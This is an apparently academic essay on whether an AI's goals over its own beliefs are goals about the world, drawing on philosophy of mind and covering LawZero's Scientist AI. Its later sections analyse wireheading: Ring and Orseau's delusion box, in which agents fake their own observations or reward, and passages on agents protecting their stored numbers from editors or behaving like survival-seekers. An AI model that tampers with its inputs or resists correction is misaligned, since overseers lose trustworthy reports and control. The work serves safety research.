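This rejoinder has the same weakness as the original comparison, because fewer parts make a design more reliable only if the parts are about equally good. Stich's proposal also leaves open whether a parent would take a pill to stop the bad feeling instead of helping. The answer depends on which belief she cannot doubt. If it is that *helping will stop the bad feeling*, she can still believe that a pill will stop it too, with less effort. She would expect the pill not to work if the belief is that *she will feel bad unless she helps*. Either belief would sustain her care through disappointing experience, but only the second would keep her from replacing it with the pill. Even with the second belief, she might accept feeling bad if something else offered enough pleasure in return.

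Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, imagines a parent who acts exactly as the direct parent does, helping whenever she believes it is best for her child. But she has the desire to help only because having it brings warm feelings and spares her guilt. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour either parent over the other.

Brunero uses her to challenge Sober and Wilson, who had argued that psychological experiments cannot refute hedonism because a hedonist can always suggest some hidden internal reward. If that reward makes no difference to behaviour, evolution cannot settle the question either, and if it does, psychologists could look for it. The pill is one way to test for it, but a parent who would refuse the pill whenever her child needed help raises the further question of in what sense the warm feeling is what she wants.

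### What a desire is about and what keeps it going

Brunero answers with two examples. Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes his health will make her mother happy. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling. Alice treats her father's health as a means. If she stopped believing it made her mother happy, she would lose this reason for wanting it. Barry's warm feeling plays no part in his reasoning, and he need not have any belief about where it comes from.

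Sober and Wilson compared people who help for internal rewards to a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping others, and whom nobody would call an altruist. Brunero replies that the comparison fails for Barry, because the addict resembles Alice in helping because he believes it will get him the drug. A hedonist could reply that Barry also wants his desire to serve as a means to the warm feeling. Brunero objects that this would make altruism impossible by definition, since any desire about one's own desires is partly about oneself. Someone who wished to be more generous would then count as an egoist for wishing it.

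Garson turns the same contrast into two theories. According to inferential hedonism, the traditional theory, people want everything other than pleasure because they believe it will bring them pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for all sorts of things, but these desires last only because they are associated with pleasure, which may come from getting the thing or from imagining it. A monk can therefore have a lifelong desire for sex that he never satisfies, and a person can long for revenge while knowing that she would not enjoy it. Silverstein's account of how people came to want contact with reality has a similar form.

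The content of a desire, which is what has to happen for it to be satisfied, is different from the process that strengthened it. So Butler could be right that people want food, honour and the good of their friends, and Bentham could also be right that pleasure and pain govern them.

Garson finds support in the work of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water, and hours later the experimenters made it nauseous. The rat's body now associated the taste with sickness, but the rat still sought out the sugar water at the next opportunity. When it tasted the water, it immediately felt sick and soon lost interest. Dickinson concludes that pleasure and pain exist to adjust how much an animal values its goals, so that the goals keep serving the body's needs.

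The experiment shows that a goal can outlast the feelings that supported it, at least until the animal has the relevant experience, but it does not show what the goal was about. The rat may have wanted sugar water, or it may have wanted pleasure and mistakenly expected sugar water to provide it. Garson accepts this point, which he credits to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, and relies on Sober and Wilson's argument to rule out the second reading. The behavior of the rats that freed their cagemates is open to the same two readings. Rats tested with a familiar strain typically opened the door again the next day, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the rats found opening it rewarding. But an action can be rewarding because the animal gets what it wanted, as Butler saw.

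Reinforcement hedonism is harder to defend as a complete theory of human motivation. Garson admits that he has no argument that pleasure is the *only* thing that sustains ultimate desires. Research on addiction suggests another mechanism. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge hypothesizes that repeated drug use makes a dopamine system so sensitive that the person goes on wanting the drug long after the pleasure has faded. Garson replies that nobody has documented a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it. But he says it would be a problem for his theory if pleasure and the strengthening of desire turned out to be separate effects of one cause.

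The distinction would still hold, because a desire can be about something other than the signal that strengthens it. A parent whose concern for her child grew out of pleasure still doesn't get what she wants if she takes a pill that cheers her up but the child stays ill. She has no more reason to take the pill instead of helping than a parent who cares about her child directly.

Her concern is less secure over time, though. Suppose she helps year after year but gets no pleasure from helping or from the thought of it. On Garson's theory, her concern would fade, even though she never decided to exchange it for anything. Someone whose goal has this history can refuse a shortcut today, and the goal can still change later if the signal stops tracking the child's condition but keeps shaping the goal.

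A score used to train an artificial system is like the pleasure in Garson's theory, because it strengthens some tendencies over others. Whether the trained system pursues the score itself is an empirical question. But a system that chooses its experiments by their expected information gain is closer to Alice, because it selects each experiment as a means to that gain. Garson's distinction gives no reason to credit such a system with a further goal about the world.

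### Keeping the link in repair

An indirect parent with dependable feelings and no pill may be nearly as good for her child as a direct one. But the two respond differently when they learn that they overlook one need in ten. The direct parent has a reason to fix this, for example by asking the school to phone her. If this raises her rate of noticing to 99%, she acts in 99% of cases. The indirect parent has no such reason, because needs she never notices don't make her feel bad. She may even prefer to leave the phone off. If her rate of noticing drops to 70%, she acts in only 66.5% of cases, even though her feelings still follow her beliefs 95% of the time. She would want the calls only if she expected to find out eventually and feel worse for having missed the problem.

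The same holds for a parent who wants to believe that her child is well. If she can keep that belief more easily by not asking, her goal gives her no reason to ask.

A goal about an inner state can therefore stand in for a goal about the world as long as the state follows the facts and the agent knows of no easier way to produce it. But the goal does not by itself give the agent a reason to maintain these conditions. In parents, natural selection could have maintained them, because families in which the feelings failed would have left fewer descendants. In an artificial system, the designers have to maintain them, which would mean finding each shortcut before the system does.

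## Is a goal over beliefs about whatever the beliefs are about?

A belief that the infection has cleared is a belief about the infection. On many theories, this is because infections, through their symptoms and test results, help to cause such beliefs. If a system aims at such beliefs, its goal would then seem to involve the infection from the start, simply because of what beliefs are. If this argument worked, designers would have much less to maintain.

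To judge the argument, we need an account of what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. Philosophers have several, and these imply different things about what a person inside an experience machine is thinking about.

### What makes a thought about a dog

According to causal theories of mental content, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them, rather than because the thoughts resemble dogs. Dennis Stampe pointed out in 1977 that resemblance doesn't settle even what a picture is of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* retells his example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

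The idea that a belief is about whatever causes it has trouble explaining mistakes. Smoke in a forest can't falsely mean fire, because without a fire there would be no smoke, but beliefs can be false. Suppose a certain pattern of brain activity occurs whenever Ann sees a dog, and one evening a fox in poor light produces the same pattern. We want to say that Ann has mistaken the fox for a dog, but if the pattern is about whatever causes it, it is about dogs-or-foxes, and she has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem.

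Other unwanted causes include LSD, a brain tumour and well-placed microelectrodes, so causal theories have to deal with the experience machine anyway. If Ann's pattern is about whatever produces it, then in the tank it is about the electrodes, and her belief is true. To count Nozick's would-be novelist as wrong about her novel, a causal theory has to separate the causes that fix content from the ones that don't.

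Fred Dretske's 1981 proposal relied on a learning period. While a child learns what dogs are, a teacher shows her real dogs in good light and corrects her when she points at a fox. A pattern in her brain acquires the function of carrying information about dogs. After that, anything else that sets it off produces a false belief. On this account, if a doctor learned to recognise a recovered patient at medical school and enters the tank at forty, she falsely believes that a recovered patient is at her desk when the tank shows her one there.

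Fodor objected that no clear line separates learning from having learned. He also pointed out that a fox appearing just before the training ended would have set off the pattern too, so the child could equally be said to have learned "dog or fox". Replying that the teacher meant dogs explains the content of one mind by the content of another. The lack of a clear line also matters for the doctor. If people go on learning all their lives, she learns from the tank too, and after thirty years her idea of a recovered patient may have come to indicate something in the program.

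In his own theory, first published in 1987, Fodor compares the causes with one another. Foxes set off the dog pattern only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still set it off even if foxes didn't. Because the dependence runs only one way, the pattern is about dogs. If a tank sends Ann's optic nerve the signals that a dog would produce, they make her think of a dog only because dogs look like that, so her thought is about a dog, and it is false.

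Adams and Aizawa replied in 1994 that an electrode placed directly on the right neurons would set off the pattern whatever dogs did. Fodor's condition then fails, and the theory no longer explains why the thought is about dogs. Since experimenters could in principle induce almost any brain event this way, the theory also can't explain what nearly all the thoughts of people who have never been near a tank are about. Fodor himself discussed another difficulty, which arises with signals to the optic nerve. If every thought of a dog had to pass through a single visual pattern, the link from dogs to the thought would depend on the link from the visual pattern to the thought, but not the other way round. By his rule, the thought would then be about the visual pattern. That pattern really is present in the tank, so Ann would be right. Real perception uses many patterns, but the Stanford Encyclopedia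 of Philosophy argues that this only changes the form of the problem.

Ruth Millikan instead explained mental content in terms of biological function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, theories like hers take the function of a body part to be, roughly, what natural selection favoured it for. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we say it is malfunctioning. These theories allow for error, because a brain state can have the function of registering dogs and still occur when there is no dog.

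Imagine rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on. If an experimenter puts one of their descendants in a tank and stimulates the neurons, the rabbit represents a dog that isn't there. It would be wrong however long it had been in the tank, even if it was born there, because time in the tank can't change what happened to its ancestors.

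According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection is that biological functions are too indefinite to fix definite contents. Freezing at anything that looked like a dog would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan answered that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. Nicholas Agar replied that, in that case, the neurons should represent a predator of a certain sort rather than a dog. Fodor also doubted that evolution could have shaped a separate brain state for every concept people have, such as skyscrapers and movie stars. Millikan allows functions that come from cultural selection, and Dretske later appealed to functions that come from conditioning. No ancestor of the doctor ever had a thought about her patient in particular, so the content of that thought has to come from her own life, which again raises the question of how long the tank takes to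 retrain her.

### Twins on another planet

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that the brain alone cannot determine the content of its states, a view philosophers call externalism. They were less concerned with how brain states get that content.

In Putnam's thought experiment of 1975, a distant planet duplicates Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H₂O. It looks and tastes the same but has another chemical make-up, XYZ. The year is 1750, so nobody on either planet can tell the difference. Oscar on Earth and his exact double each say "Water is wet." Putnam held that Oscar is talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, and others soon extended the point from words to beliefs. If that is right, two people can be alike in every internal respect and have different beliefs. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the doubles can't be quite exact, but philosophers ignore this.)

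Burge varied the community instead of the liquid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* gives his example using a man called Larry, who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only the joints, and he would accept a doctor's correction. If the same man, with the same internal history, lived among people who used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that included his, his belief would be true, but it would be about a different condition.

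Neither Putnam nor Burge placed beliefs outside the head. Donald Davidson compared beliefs to sunburn, which is on the skin but counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical mark left by a lamp would not be sunburn.

The doctor who enters the tank at forty has had decades of contact with water, patients and other English speakers, so on her first day inside, "the infection has cleared" still means what it meant the day before. Over time, its meaning may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes cases of people who unknowingly move from Earth to its twin. According to many externalists, their thoughts are about H₂O at first and about XYZ once they have lived there long enough, though they notice no change. Nozick's customers plug in for life, so by the same reasoning a customer might start out deceived about infections and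 end up with true beliefs about something in the program.

### Brains that have always been in a vat

Externalists think a change of surroundings can change which beliefs a person has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* points out that they therefore can't take for granted the usual assumption in stories about brains in vats, that the victim has the same beliefs we have, except that hers are false.

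In 1981 Putnam imagined a universe that has only ever contained brains in vats and the computers that feed them experiences. He assumed that a word can refer to a thing only if there is a suitable causal connection between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* illustrates this with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Few people would say that the ant had represented Churchill. A brain in Putnam's universe lacks a suitable causal connection to trees and vats, so it can't think that it is a brain in a vat. Its word "vat" might refer to images of vats in its experience, to the electrical impulses that cause those images, or to the parts of the program that send the impulses. In each case, the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false when such a brain thinks it.

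Putnam concluded too quickly that we are not brains in vats, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* explains. He had shown at most that a lifelong vat brain would be right to say "I am not a brain in a vat" in its own language. To conclude that we are not brains in vats, we would already need to know that we speak English and not the language of the vat. The part of his argument that matters for belief goals, about what a vat brain's words refer to, doesn't depend on that conclusion.

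In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) argues that someone who has spent her whole life in a simulation has mostly true beliefs. Suppose a woman's brain has always exchanged signals with a computer simulation of a whole world, and she believes she has hair and lives in Tucson. On his account, her word "hair" has never referred to the hair outside the simulation. It refers to something made of bits, and she has that, so her belief is true. If she learned that she was in a simulation, she would still be right that tables exist, but she would discover what they are made of, much as people do when they learn quantum mechanics.

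Chalmers reaches the opposite conclusion about someone who entered a simulation recently. If scientists in Tucson connect a man to a simulation in which he flies to Las Vegas and gambles, his belief that he is in a casino is false. Chalmers argues that this is because the man's conception of reality is "anchored" to the world where he has spent most of his life. His older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, are still true.

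Nozick's machine resembles the Las Vegas case, since everyone who uses it had a life before. Thorpe similarly observes in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument* that Putnam's vat argument, if it works, can show a person that she has not always been in a vat, but cannot rule out that someone put her there recently. Chalmers also requires a simulation detailed enough to have an element for every particle in the simulated world, while Nozick's scientists only have to stimulate a brain so that someone seems to be writing a novel. If the tank plays back a recording, it may contain nothing with enough structure to be a novel or a friend, even for a person who has spent her whole life inside.

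Chalmers still defends his view in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024) against opponents including Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who deny that the objects in a simulation would be real in the way he claims. Horgan thinks that our words for space can refer only to things that meet certain conditions, and that a simulation fails to meet them. Chalmers replies that this is a theoretical judgement that intuition doesn't clearly support.

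If he is right, someone could come to have true beliefs in an odd way, by changing what the beliefs are about. A doctor who wanted to be right about infections could stay in a detailed simulation until her thoughts were about simulated infections. Her beliefs would then be true, but nobody would have cured her patient, and she might be no better at judging evidence than before.

### The argument in steps

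The argument that a belief goal is really a world goal can now be stated in full.

1. The world causes the system's beliefs.
2. Beliefs that the world causes in the right way are about the world.
3. The system's goal is over its beliefs.
4. Therefore, the system's goal is about the world.

Even if the first two premises are true of a system that is not in a tank, the argument is invalid. Premise 3 is about what the score takes as its input, while the conclusion is about what has to be the case for the goal to succeed. Connecting them requires a further premise, that a goal which concerns a thing also concerns whatever that thing is about.

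A goal about beliefs need not be about whatever those beliefs are about. Someone who wants a map of Paris doesn't thereby want Paris itself to be any particular way. The map is about Paris, and Paris helped to cause it, through the surveyors who measured its streets. But if she buys the map at noon and the city burns down at one, she still has what she wanted. Similarly, a complaint about the small print in a book on whales is not about whales.

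The woman with the map does at least need it to be a map of Paris. Likewise, the second doctor wants the belief that *his patient is cured*, and a belief about the weather would not satisfy him. The content identifies which belief he wants, but he can get that belief even if it is false.

An entropy score doesn't depend on what the beliefs are about. If a system is 90% sure of one theory and 10% sure of its rival, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits whether the theories concern yeast or the motion of a planet. The score can even be computed from numbers that aren't about anything. Davidson imagined lightning reducing him to ashes in a swamp while an exact physical replica of him came into being by pure coincidence. He held that the replica would have no thoughts, presumably because it lacked the right causal history. Likewise, if lightning happened to write 0.9 and 0.1 into a blank memory chip,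 those numbers would be about nothing, and the formula would still give 0.47 bits.

### Knowing and believing

Changing premise 3 can repair the argument. Suppose the system's goal is to *know* whether the infection has cleared. Internalists and externalists about belief agree that nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining. Likewise, the system achieves its goal only if its belief about the infection is true. If we hold the system's confidence fixed and change the state of the infection, the system no longer achieves its goal, which is how we recognised a world goal earlier.

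Knowing *that* a patient is cured is different from knowing *whether* he is cured, though. The first requires a cure, while the second requires only that one's belief follow the facts, whichever way they turn out. Imagine two hospitals, each with 100 patients, of whom 70 have recovered. In one, the doctor has a perfect test and gives no further treatment. In the other, the doctor has only forged reports that list every patient as recovered, and she fully believes them. The table counts the patients for whom each goal would succeed.

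| The doctor's goal for each patient | Perfect test | Forged reports |
|---|---|---|
| To believe that he is cured | 70 | 100 |
| To be certain either way | 100 | 100 |
| To have a true belief about whether he is cured | 100 | 70 |
| To know whether he is cured | 100 | 0 |
| To know that he is cured | 70 | 0 |

Only the last three goals are met less well with the forgeries, and they are the only ones whose success depends on the patients' actual condition. The difference between 70 and 0 comes from luck, as with the doctor in the tank whose patient happened to recover outside it.

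Suppose the doctor with the perfect test now cures the other 30 patients. The goals of believing and of knowing *that* each patient is cured are now met for all 100 patients, up from 70. The other three goals were already met for all 100. So a goal can depend on the world without favouring one state of the patient over another. If a doctor only wants to know whether her patients are cured, that goal gives her a reason to examine them but no reason to treat them.

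An entropy score belongs in the second row, with the goal of being certain either way. An accuracy score is a graded version of the third row, since a lucky guess scores as high as a careful inference. A designer who wanted the fourth row would need a formula that also depends on how the system formed its belief.

Accuracy also has a practical drawback, which is that someone has to supply the truth before it can be scored. Developers can often do this in training by using questions with known answers. But when a system chooses an experiment on an open question, it has to use its own estimate of the gain in accuracy, which, as we saw, equals the expected fall in entropy. It may therefore choose the same experiment as a system that seeks only certainty, although if the instrument turns out to be faulty, only the system that seeks accuracy has failed at its goal.

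A doctor who wants to know whether her patient is cured should also refuse the colleague's forged test result, since she can foresee that it would give her a belief that isn't knowledge. So the repaired argument is valid, but its conclusion is about systems whose goal is knowledge, and the entropy formula doesn't describe such a system.

### Beliefs that need the right surroundings

An externalist might try to keep the original premise. On her view, Oscar can believe that water is wet only because he has lived around water, or among people who have. His double, who has never encountered water, can't have that belief however similar his brain is. So if somebody's goal is to believe that water is wet, achieving it requires something outside his head. The goal is like wanting a mosquito bite, to use a comparison from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A surgeon could make an identical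 mark, but it wouldn't be a mosquito bite unless a mosquito had made it.

This version is valid, and it affects what we said about lives that feel the same from the inside. If beliefs depend partly on surroundings, two people with the same brain states can have different beliefs, so a score based on the full contents of their beliefs could differ between them.

However, the surroundings have to supply very little. Larry's belief that he has arthritis in his thigh requires a community with a word for arthritis, but not arthritis in his thigh. The second doctor's belief requires that his patient exists, or once existed, and that the doctor has had some connection with him. It also requires contact with infections, or with people who talk about them. All of this is already in place when the colleague offers the forged report, and the forgery changes none of it. Externalism therefore adds a condition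 about the world to the doctor's goal, but that condition doesn't require the patient to be cured.

The condition might make a difference over a long stay in the tank. If the doctor's thoughts gradually came to be about simulated infections, he would no longer have the belief he wanted about real ones. His goal would have failed, but he would feel as certain and satisfied as before. A goal whose failure he can't detect is unlikely to guide what he does from day to day, although he could take it into account before he goes in.

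The premise is also disputed. In a 2009 poll of philosophers, 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism, 20% preferred internalism, and 29% gave some other answer. Tim Crane thinks Burge has misdescribed his own case. He argues that the patient has the same concept in both communities, the wider one, and merely expresses it badly in ours, because the patient is disposed to use the word in the same way in both. Paul Boghossian imagines a Dry Earth, where people like us are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills the lakes and runs from the taps. He argues that externalists can't plausibly explain what these people mean by "water". Fodor thought for some years that Oscar and his double also share a "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside them and explains why they behave alike. He later decided that psychology probably doesn't need this notion.

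A designer who uses entropy can ignore this dispute. If Oscar is 90% sure that water boils at a lower temperature on mountains, his double is 90% sure of the corresponding claim about XYZ. Externalists say the two believe different things and internalists disagree, but on either view the entropy is 0.47 bits for each of them.

### Experiments and memory chips

Someone could also defend the conclusion by pointing to what the system has to do. If only a blood test can settle the question, a system that wants to be certain will want the test. But it wants the test only as a means, as the indirect parent wanted her child to do well. If it learns of an easier way to become certain, such as rewriting its own observations, it no longer has this reason to want the test.

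Even when a system has no shortcut to the belief it wants, its instrumental goals concern a different part of the world from the one the belief is about. To find out whether the infection has cleared, it needs a sample, a working analyser and perhaps a cooperative nurse, but nothing in its plan requires the infection to be any different. Similarly, the woman who wants a map of Paris may have to walk to a bookshop, but the bookshop doesn't have to be in Paris.

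One could also argue that beliefs are themselves part of the world. A belief in a brain is, or depends on, a state of that brain, and a program's probabilities are numbers stored in its memory. A goal to hold a certain belief is then a goal for a certain physical object to be in a certain state. Burge and Colin McGinn have denied that beliefs are identical with brain states, arguing that the brain state could have been the same in surroundings where the belief was different. Davidson replied that a sunburn is identical with a state of the skin, even though that state could have had another cause. This dispute doesn't need to be settled for a program, because its score is calculated from numbers in its memory, which is physical.

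So the conclusion is true if "the world" includes the inside of the computer. But in that sense every goal is a goal about the world, including the wish to feel calm, and we would need new words to distinguish the doctor who needs a change in the patient's body from the one who needs a change in his own brain. The argument also no longer depends on the beliefs being about the patient, since a goal to have a meaningless string of digits in memory would count as a goal about the world too.

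The physical reading is a reminder that a belief goal can have consequences outside the mind. A system that needs certain numbers to stay in its memory may have a use for electricity, spare parts and protection from people who might edit those numbers. These would again be means, and they would have nothing to do with infections, even if the numbers were about infections.

### When variables get their meaning from sentences

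So far we have assumed that a system's probabilities are about something, and that we know what. This is usually a safe assumption for a simple statistical model. A programmer creates a variable for each thing of interest and trains the model on examples, so the variable for "infected" gets its meaning from patients whom doctors have labelled as infected. The assumption is harder to justify for things that nobody has labelled or directly observed, such as hidden causes.

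LawZero's planned predictor, the Scientist AI, is supposed to get around this with language. In a talk, Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that each variable is a statement in ordinary words, and that the text gives the variable its meaning. One variable might be "The infection in this patient's left lung has cleared." The system can assign it a probability even if no such sentence appeared in its training data, because it has seen the same words in other combinations. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out about things that nobody observed.)

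Fornasiere and colleagues describe the meanings as "anchored" by the reuse of words across many contexts. This should help because each new context rules out some wrong readings. Suppose the number attached to "the infection has cleared" tracked whether the hospital's records would report a recovery, not whether the infection had cleared. The two nearly always agree in discharge notes. But the word "infection" also occurs in accounts of fevers that come back, bacteria that survive a course of antibiotics, and tests that missed them. A system that read "infection" as "what the records report" would make poor predictions about those texts.

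The designers also process the training data to separate facts from reports. Unless a statement is known to be true, the data records only that a particular source made it. For example, "The infection has cleared" becomes "The discharge note of 3 May states that the infection has cleared." The system therefore has separate variables for the fact and the report, which an ordinary language model might blur into one. This directly addresses a version of the disjunction problem, in which a variable might mean "it is so, or somebody wrote that it is so".

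But the sentence and the number may be about different things. A sentence such as "the infection has cleared" gets its meaning from a shared convention, so it means the same whatever produces it. The number next to it is a network's output, and what it tracks depends on how training shaped the network. Because words are reused across contexts, training brings the number into line with the sentence's meaning wherever a mismatch would cause bad predictions. But if two readings agree in every training context, training may not rule out either. Causal theories have the same problem with jade. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that made people think of one would have made them think of the other, so the pattern of causes favoured neither.

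Interpretations of a belief that fit every case so far can still differ in new situations. Saul Kripke drew a general argument of this kind from Wittgenstein. We have applied any word only a finite number of times, and many different rules fit those uses but differ on the next one. Most philosophers resist the conclusion that there is therefore no fact about what an individual means. The problem is more ordinary for a trained predictor. In a case unlike any in its data, the network will still produce a number, but the label on that output doesn't guarantee that the number is a probability for what the label describes.

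When an audience member asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio raised the possibility that the meaning of a hidden variable "somehow drifts into some other thing". He said he had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested designing evaluations that compare the meanings of the system's variables with those of a normal language model.

Such a comparison could catch a predictor that had begun to use "cleared" in a private sense. It also fits Burge's picture, in which Larry means arthritis partly because he would let competent speakers correct him. But the normal model is another network trained on text, and it may share the predictor's misreading. The comparison would also be least useful on the questions for which people would most want a Scientist AI, those whose correct answers go beyond what anybody has written. A disagreement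 there might mean that the predictor's words had changed meaning, or that it had discovered something.

An objective over beliefs would do nothing to stop a variable's meaning from drifting, and could encourage it to drift. Suppose a system starts at 50/50 on a variable labelled "the infection has cleared". If the variable tracks the infection, a blood test might leave the system 90% sure, a gain of 0.53 bits. If it tracks what the laboratory will report, seeing the report might leave the system 99% sure, a gain of 0.92 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so if training rewarded the larger gain and the meaning was free to change, it would tend to shift towards whatever was easiest to be certain about. The Scientist AI's estimator is instead meant to be trained to give accurate probabilities, so where the data includes a known answer, a drifted variable would produce errors that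 training could correct. A hidden variable has no known answer, so the correction has to come indirectly, through whatever the variable helps to predict.

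## What does an agent do when it can control its own inputs?

A drifting variable can make certainty easier to reach by changing what a system's numbers represent. An agent that can manipulate its own sensors can become certain more directly, by supplying the evidence itself. This is a form of wireheading, which is named after a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current by pressing a bar. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, write that the rats quickly became addicted, "even forgetting to eat and sleep". Doctors have seen similar effects in patients with brain electrodes.

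The current gave the rats the signal that food would normally give them, without the food. But a rat can learn to press the bar without understanding the electrode. It presses once by accident, and the current makes it more likely to press again. In Garson's terms this is reinforcement, and we can't infer from it whether the rat was seeking the signal when it used to look for food. AI theorists have asked about an agent that could work out in advance what the bar would do.

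### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, put this question in mathematical form. At each step an agent sends out an action and receives an observation. Between the agent and the rest of its environment sits a delusion box, which can change each observation before the agent receives it. The agent's action therefore has two parts, an ordinary act in the environment and a program d for the box. If the environment sends the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

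o = d(oᵉ)

The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace this program with any other, including one that ignores the environment and always shows the same thing.

Ring and Orseau based their four agents on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its history of actions and observations, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total of future reward. No computer could run it, but theorists can use it to study what an agent would do if it overlooked nothing. The four agents differ mainly in their utility functions.

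| Agent | Utility after a history h | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward number in the latest observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it correctly predicts its next input, otherwise 0 | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments that fit h | Not consistently |

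**Reward.** The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

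P > Pr + (1 − P), which simplifies to P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is 67% if r is 0.5 and 91% if r is 0.9. These figures favor honest work. An agent that expected 0.5 from honest work in every world, and nothing from a box that did not exist, would switch once P passed 50%.

Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure of the box for their argument to hold. Once it is certain, it chooses the box whenever r is below 1. Africa and Ting (2025) prove a similar result in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* and test it on language models. If manipulation is always available and always gives a reward of 1, while the reward for honest work never exceeds some lower amount, manipulation is the better choice however heavily the agent discounts the future.

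Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal only in terms of its observations. A robot with the goal of reaching the kitchen would succeed by receiving the images that a kitchen produces. The agent's utility halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the kitchen would take ten steps, while the box could show the right image after one. If the agent gives the box a probability P of working, reaching the kitchen is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻¹, so the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. This threshold would be even lower if the kitchen were further away.

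When an agent tries to predict its inputs, each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possible environments, weighted by probability. If the true environment had a prior probability of 1/1,024, the agent would need about ten errors to identify it. But if all the environments with a box that lets the agent set its own inputs had a combined prior of 1/8, it would need only about three errors to conclude that it was in one of them. It could then program the box to show an endless row of zeros, and its predictions would be accurate because it wrote the sequence it was predicting.

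The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as it can. Suppose there are 16 equally likely environments, four of which have a box, and the agent is in one of those four. All four would show whatever the agent programs the box to show, so that output can't distinguish between them, and the total prior probability of the remaining environments can't fall below 4/16. By observing the environment through an unaltered box, the agent might rule out all but one, which would reduce the total to 1/16 and remove 4 bits of uncertainty instead of 2. The argument depends on the agent remembering what it programmed, since it could otherwise mistake the box's output for new information.

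Ring and Orseau give this last argument only for a variant that already knows which environment it is in. That variant forecasts its observations correctly, but its score still counts the environments that a learner would not yet have ruled out. They expect an agent that is still learning to behave similarly. This is plausible, but their argument doesn't cover the learning agent, which is the only one of the two a designer could build. They also call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems. Orseau later developed other knowledge-seeking agents, which Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* as exploring out of an intrinsic desire for surprise.

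Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeker is interested "only in some inner value". But the knowledge-seeker's score is inner too, since it depends on how much of the agent's own prior probability its observations rule out. It has no incentive to fake those observations because it can't learn anything from a message it wrote itself. An agent can therefore prefer real observations even if its goal is about its own beliefs. Conversely, an agent whose goal sounds like reaching a place in the world may prefer a picture of that place.

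A reward-seeker that uses the box can still pay attention to the world, because it needs to change only the reward number and can leave the rest of each observation intact. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, since it will collect the maximum reward for as long as its code stays intact. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma, because watching for danger exposes it to surprises that can make its predictions wrong.

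### Utility in the modelled world

Bill Hibbard proposed the main answer to the delusion box in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which begins with an example about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the house, built from past observations, rather than on what he currently sees. A film of happy dogs would not change the judgement, because he would add what he saw to his model of make-believe rather than his model of the house.

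An agent could work in the same two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then applies its utility function to the world as the model describes it. Since the agent is usually unsure of the hidden state of that world, it averages over the possibilities:

utility of a history = Σ P(hidden state | history) × utility of that hidden state

The history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations, so if the agent has covered its own camera, the model can take this into account when it interprets a black image.

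Hibbard proves that one small agent of this kind would not use its delusion box. Its environment has three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed cycle, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can see two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly states the third. The hidden variable always copies the value that one of the visible ones had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can be right every time. The agent can also use the delusion box to replace both observations with values it chooses, but then it no longer sees the errors, and they accumulate. After a hundred steps its answer would be right only about 66% of the time.

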